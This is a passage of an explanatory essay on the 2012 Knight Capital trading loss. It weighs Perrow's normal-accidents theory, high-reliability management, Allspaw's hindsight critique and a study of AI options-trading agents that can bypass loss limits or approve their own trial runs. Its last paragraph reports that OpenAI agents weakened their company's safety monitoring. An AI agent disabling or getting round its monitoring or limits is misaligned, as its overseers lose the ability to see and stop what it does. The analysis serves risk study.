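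The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in the 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the models removed both effects. The simulation covered false news and cascades but not a fault like Knight's, so it supports the lesson from Knight only indirectly.

The same researchers, Wang and Saxena (2026), went on to examine 26 AI systems that brokers and developers already offer for trading options, in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something, such as shares, at a fixed price. A person who sells the right to buy shares without owning those shares can lose an unlimited amount, because the share price can keep rising. The paper does not mention Knight, but it cites the SEC's market access rule, which Knight broke, as a basis for two of the safeguards the researchers looked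 for.

Of the 26 systems, 17 could trade without a person approving each order, 13 could incur an unlimited loss, and 10 could do both. Wang and Saxena chose nine of the systems for their variety, so the full sample isn't representative. The other 17 are all the broker interfaces and academic systems they found, plus the more popular open-source projects. Of those 17, 13 could trade without approval, 11 could incur an unlimited loss, and nine could do both.

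These counts are based on the most permissive settings in each system's code or documentation, and customers may use safer ones. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

In one example, the interface from the broker Webull contains limits on the size and value of orders, but the parts of the program that check options orders never use them. Knight's $2 million account limit was disconnected in much the same way. At another broker, tastytrade, an agent has to complete a trial run before it can place an order, but the same agent can request the trial and approve the result. The trial may catch a careless mistake, but it isn't an independent check.

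Human approval doesn't solve the problem either. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require customers to approve every order their AI agents draft, but customers can still approve a trade with unlimited potential losses if their account permits it. Wang and Saxena point out that such an order can look routine, as the customer orders at Knight would have.

Limits on order size are not enough for options, because even a small sale of options can lose without limit. Four of the 13 systems that could reach an unlimited loss already had some kind of size limit. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that brokers calculate the worst possible loss on each order before sending it, and reject the order if that loss is unlimited or above the account's cap. Only four of the 22 systems that could place orders did this.

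## Was the loss a case of tight coupling, interacting machines or irreversible error?

Each description fits only part of what happened at Knight. The router was tightly coupled to the exchanges once the market opened, but Knight had years before that to find the fault. Other firms' machines traded with the router but didn't cause it to fail, so the Flash Crash is a much better example of interacting machines. Most of the unwanted trades were not cancelled, but only because regulators followed a rule on cancelling trades, and the firm survived the loss.

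### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them, because they combine complex interactions with tight coupling. In complex interactions, parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. Perrow described tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

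An accident is "normal" in Perrow's sense if it follows from the structure of the system, so people should expect one sooner or later, even if such accidents are rare. He also doubted that extra safety devices would help much, because they add parts that can interact and may make operators overconfident.

Min and Borch (2022) argue in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that automated markets meet both conditions. Many firms' programs watch the same lists of orders and respond to changes within millionths of a second, and a price change on one exchange quickly spreads to others.

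Knight's fault fits the first condition well. Knight left old code on its servers, moved that code's counter, reused its flag and then missed a server. The loss required all four, and the first two had done no harm for years. Knight then made things worse by restoring the old software, which is also the sort of mistake Perrow would expect from operators who can't see the interaction they're facing.

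Tight coupling describes only the last stage of the failure. Knight had seven years to catch the error after its programmers moved the counter. Even on the morning of the loss, the first error e-mails arrived about an hour and a half before the market opened. That slack ended at 9:30, when the router began trading faster than anyone could follow.

In one respect, Knight's systems were too loosely connected. The record of filled orders never reached the router, and the 33 Account could not trigger a block on further orders. A connection at either point could have stopped the trading early.

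The SEC blamed Knight's management. It found that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the problem with the counter. Such precautions were not unusual, since other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing software.

Knight had also reviewed its controls in 2011, before the market access rule took effect. Its staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied with it, but never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. When another system caused the $7.5 million loss that October, Knight fixed that system but did not examine its others.

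None of this refutes Perrow. Almost every accident includes a step at which someone could have prevented it, but he claims that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually fail in some other way, and one case can't test that claim. However, Perrow used the term "normal accident" more strictly than some of his followers do. Min and Borch note that he refused to apply it to the 2008 financial crisis because he blamed the crisis on human actions such as financiers' wrongdoing. Nobody has shown that wrongdoing of that kind led to Knight's error, but because the firm skipped cheap precautions, its loss is still a weak example of an accident that good management could not have prevented.

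### How a more careful firm behaved

A rival group of researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They call these high-reliability organisations and credit their safety record to good management. Such organisations look hard for small failures, distrust simple explanations of them and practise recovering from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank. Knight did poorly at looking for small failures and questioning simple explanations, judging by its response to the $7.5 million error.

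Most of these model organisations are public bodies with few competitors, so a trading firm may not be able to copy them. Min and Borch, both at Copenhagen Business School, examined whether one could. They and their colleagues carried out 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. The pair also studied Tyler Capital, a London company with about 50 staff that trades entirely through machine learning. They visited it three times, interviewed 18 of its people and read its internal incident reports.

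In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables that connected Tyler to the United States. Tyler's trading system sat in a data centre in Illinois and kept working normally, but the staff in London could no longer monitor it closely. The head of trading followed a procedure written in advance, decided that their slower backup tool wasn't good enough and used the kill switch. The firm had lost no money on the failure, and it stayed out of the market until the connection returned about twelve hours later.

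Knight's staff, by contrast, watched billions of dollars of unwanted positions build up while the router stayed connected. The comparison shows that a trading firm can prepare for this kind of decision, but not that such preparation prevents disasters, because Tyler is one firm and, by Min and Borch's account, an unusual one. Its managers waived anonymity and hoped to set a standard for the industry.

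Tyler also took almost 30 minutes to use its switch. At Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost about $307 million. Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a fault in the trading itself, but they accept that firms need automatic controls as well as careful staff. They quote Scharre's warning that autonomous machines would have to be highly reliable by themselves, because the people who make an organisation reliable are absent while the machines operate.

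### Allspaw's objection

Knight looks careless compared with Tyler. John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, warned in 2013 that such judgements rest heavily on hindsight. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, he went through the SEC's order paragraph by paragraph and argued that nobody should treat the order as an accident investigation.

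His first point was that the SEC's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules require. American aviation has one body that regulates airlines and another that investigates crashes, but electronic trading has only the regulator. His second point was that "could have" statements describe a world in which the accident didn't happen and don't explain why people acted as they did.

The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code. The order doesn't explain why he believed this, or why programmers moved the counter in 2005. It also doesn't record whether the staff often received similar error e-mails on days when nothing was wrong. Allspaw suggests imagining that Knight had lost only $1,000 and asking whether its precautions would still seem so bad.

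Allspaw is right about the limits of the SEC's order as an explanation, since its evidence doesn't show that Knight's engineers were reckless. But his claim that the order doesn't help prevent future accidents is too strong. Comparing the stock orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault, whatever the technician had been thinking.

He also argues that the SEC judged Knight's controls by the outcome, so that by its logic they must have been adequate the day before the loss. But the SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year earlier. It announced this only after the loss, but the controls it described had also been missing on days when nothing went wrong.

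Allspaw makes a stronger point when he says that a second check guarantees nothing. He cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who led a review of the Space Shuttle's software in 1992. NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain the code, and the review still found worrying gaps. Allspaw's point is closer to Perrow's view than to the SEC's, although the SEC claimed only that a check could have caught Knight's particular mistake.

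### "Normal AI accidents"

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) applies almost all of Perrow's theory to AI. He argues that many AI systems are opaque even to their makers and often act too fast for a supervisor to catch an error. Their developers and operators also have aims other than safety, and competition, especially between armed forces, pushes them towards speed and away from testing. Maas concludes that governments should treat serious accidents as inevitable.

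He allows for exceptions. Software that advises courts on sentencing may be biased, but people act on its advice slowly enough to notice errors. In fields such as healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which makes it easier to share lessons. His argument is theoretical, with no data on how often AI systems fail, and he describes his recommendations as largely speculative.

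Maas mentions flash crashes and Scharre's flash war but never Knight. The case would have suited his argument about speed but not his argument about opacity, because Knight's programmers could read their code and work out what it would do. It also complicates his worry that people may not learn from near misses in opaque systems because they don't recognise them. Knight could not have overlooked its $7.5 million error and still learned very little from it.

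### Other firms' machines

Knight's trading contributed to price moves of over five percent in 75 stocks, 37 of which moved by more than ten percent. The most striking case was a tiny company, Wizzard Software. Its shares rose to $14.76 from the previous day's close of $3.50, according to Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*.

The disturbance didn't spread far. The S&P 500 fell by just over four points, roughly 0.3 percent, and soon recovered (Los Angeles Times, *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares*, 2012). Other firms' programs apparently detected the burst of orders and traded too, which may have widened some price swings, but they were responding to a failure that had already happened.

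Knight's router would have lost track of its orders and kept sending them even if every other firm had traded by hand on 1 August. The Flash Crash, by contrast, depended on automated traders reacting to one another's sales, so it would probably not have happened in the same way without other firms' machines.

Min and Borch give another example of interacting machines from that day in 2010. The New York Stock Exchange's direct data feeds were only about 0.008 seconds late, but its data for several stocks reached the public feed more than 20 seconds late on average. Many trading firms compare the two feeds as a safety check. When the feeds disagreed, the firms' programs stopped trading, which left fewer buyers in a falling market. According to the official report, these pauses were not a dominant cause, though later researchers have disputed this.

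Each firm acted prudently, yet together they may have made the crash worse. Min and Borch say this supports Perrow's doubts about safety devices. The evidence is mixed, however, because the market began to recover after another safety device, the Chicago exchange's five-second pause, stopped trading for everyone.

The main practical reason to distinguish the two events is that customers can go elsewhere when one firm stops trading, but may have nowhere to go if many firms withdraw together. Knight needed to stop at once, and it told its customers that morning to send their orders to other firms. Because many firms may withdraw together, Min and Borch suggest stronger duties on market makers to keep trading in bad conditions, while accepting that a firm must sometimes be free to use its kill switch. One existing duty, in the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement, requires derivatives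 market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day.

### Which trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange's operator let most of Knight's trades stand. It cancelled some in six stocks, but only those at least 30 percent above or below the opening price, the Los Angeles Times reported. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* lists Wizzard's cut-off price as $4.68, so a purchase at $4.67 stood, although that was a third more than the previous day's close.

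Knight wanted to cancel more trades. The SEC refused to bend its rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the campaign group Better Markets in *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). About a decade earlier, officials had agreed to void the trades when Knight sold a million of its own shares by mistake, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted on the blog It's a Weird Weird Weird World as *Knight’s $440 Million Loss Sealed By New Rules* (2012).

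The rules had changed because of the Flash Crash. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, as FOW reported, but an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back because the cut-off was a 60 percent price move. The exchanges had chosen that figure themselves, and the SEC's notice *Self-Regulatory Organizations* mentions reports that the lack of clear guidelines had added to investors' confusion. By 2012 the rules were clearer, and Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, was unwilling to make an exception for Knight. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as saying there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from the firm's mistake.

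The trades were therefore reversible in principle, unlike a missile strike on the wrong aircraft. The exchanges could have cancelled many more of them, but at the expense of people who had traded with Knight in good faith and might already have acted on those trades. Regulators decided that Knight should bear the cost.

Knight also got rid of its unwanted positions by the next day, but it could not recover the money. In this sense its loss was more lasting than that of the Flash Crash, when share values fell by some $1 trillion but recovered most of that within half an hour. In the Wall Street Journal report that Better Markets cited, experts said Knight's loss of capital worried regulators more than the Flash Crash had.

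A firm may survive a loss even if nobody can undo it. Knight's shareholders lost about 70 percent of their equity, but the business carried on under new owners. Jefferies, one of the six investors, devised the rescue, according to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*. A rescue was possible because the damage had fallen mainly on Knight, so other firms still had the money to save it.

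### How AI agents differ from Knight's router

Knight's router followed fixed rules. It repeated the same mistake whenever the same conditions arose, and its programmers could trace the cause by reading the code. It also did nothing to keep itself running, so the unwanted orders stopped once Knight's staff disabled the faulty code.

Machine learning doesn't necessarily change that last point. Tyler's system developed its own trading strategies from data, and the head of trading could still turn it off. But in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An automatic limit of the kind Knight lacked would restrain such an agent only if the agent couldn't change or bypass it.
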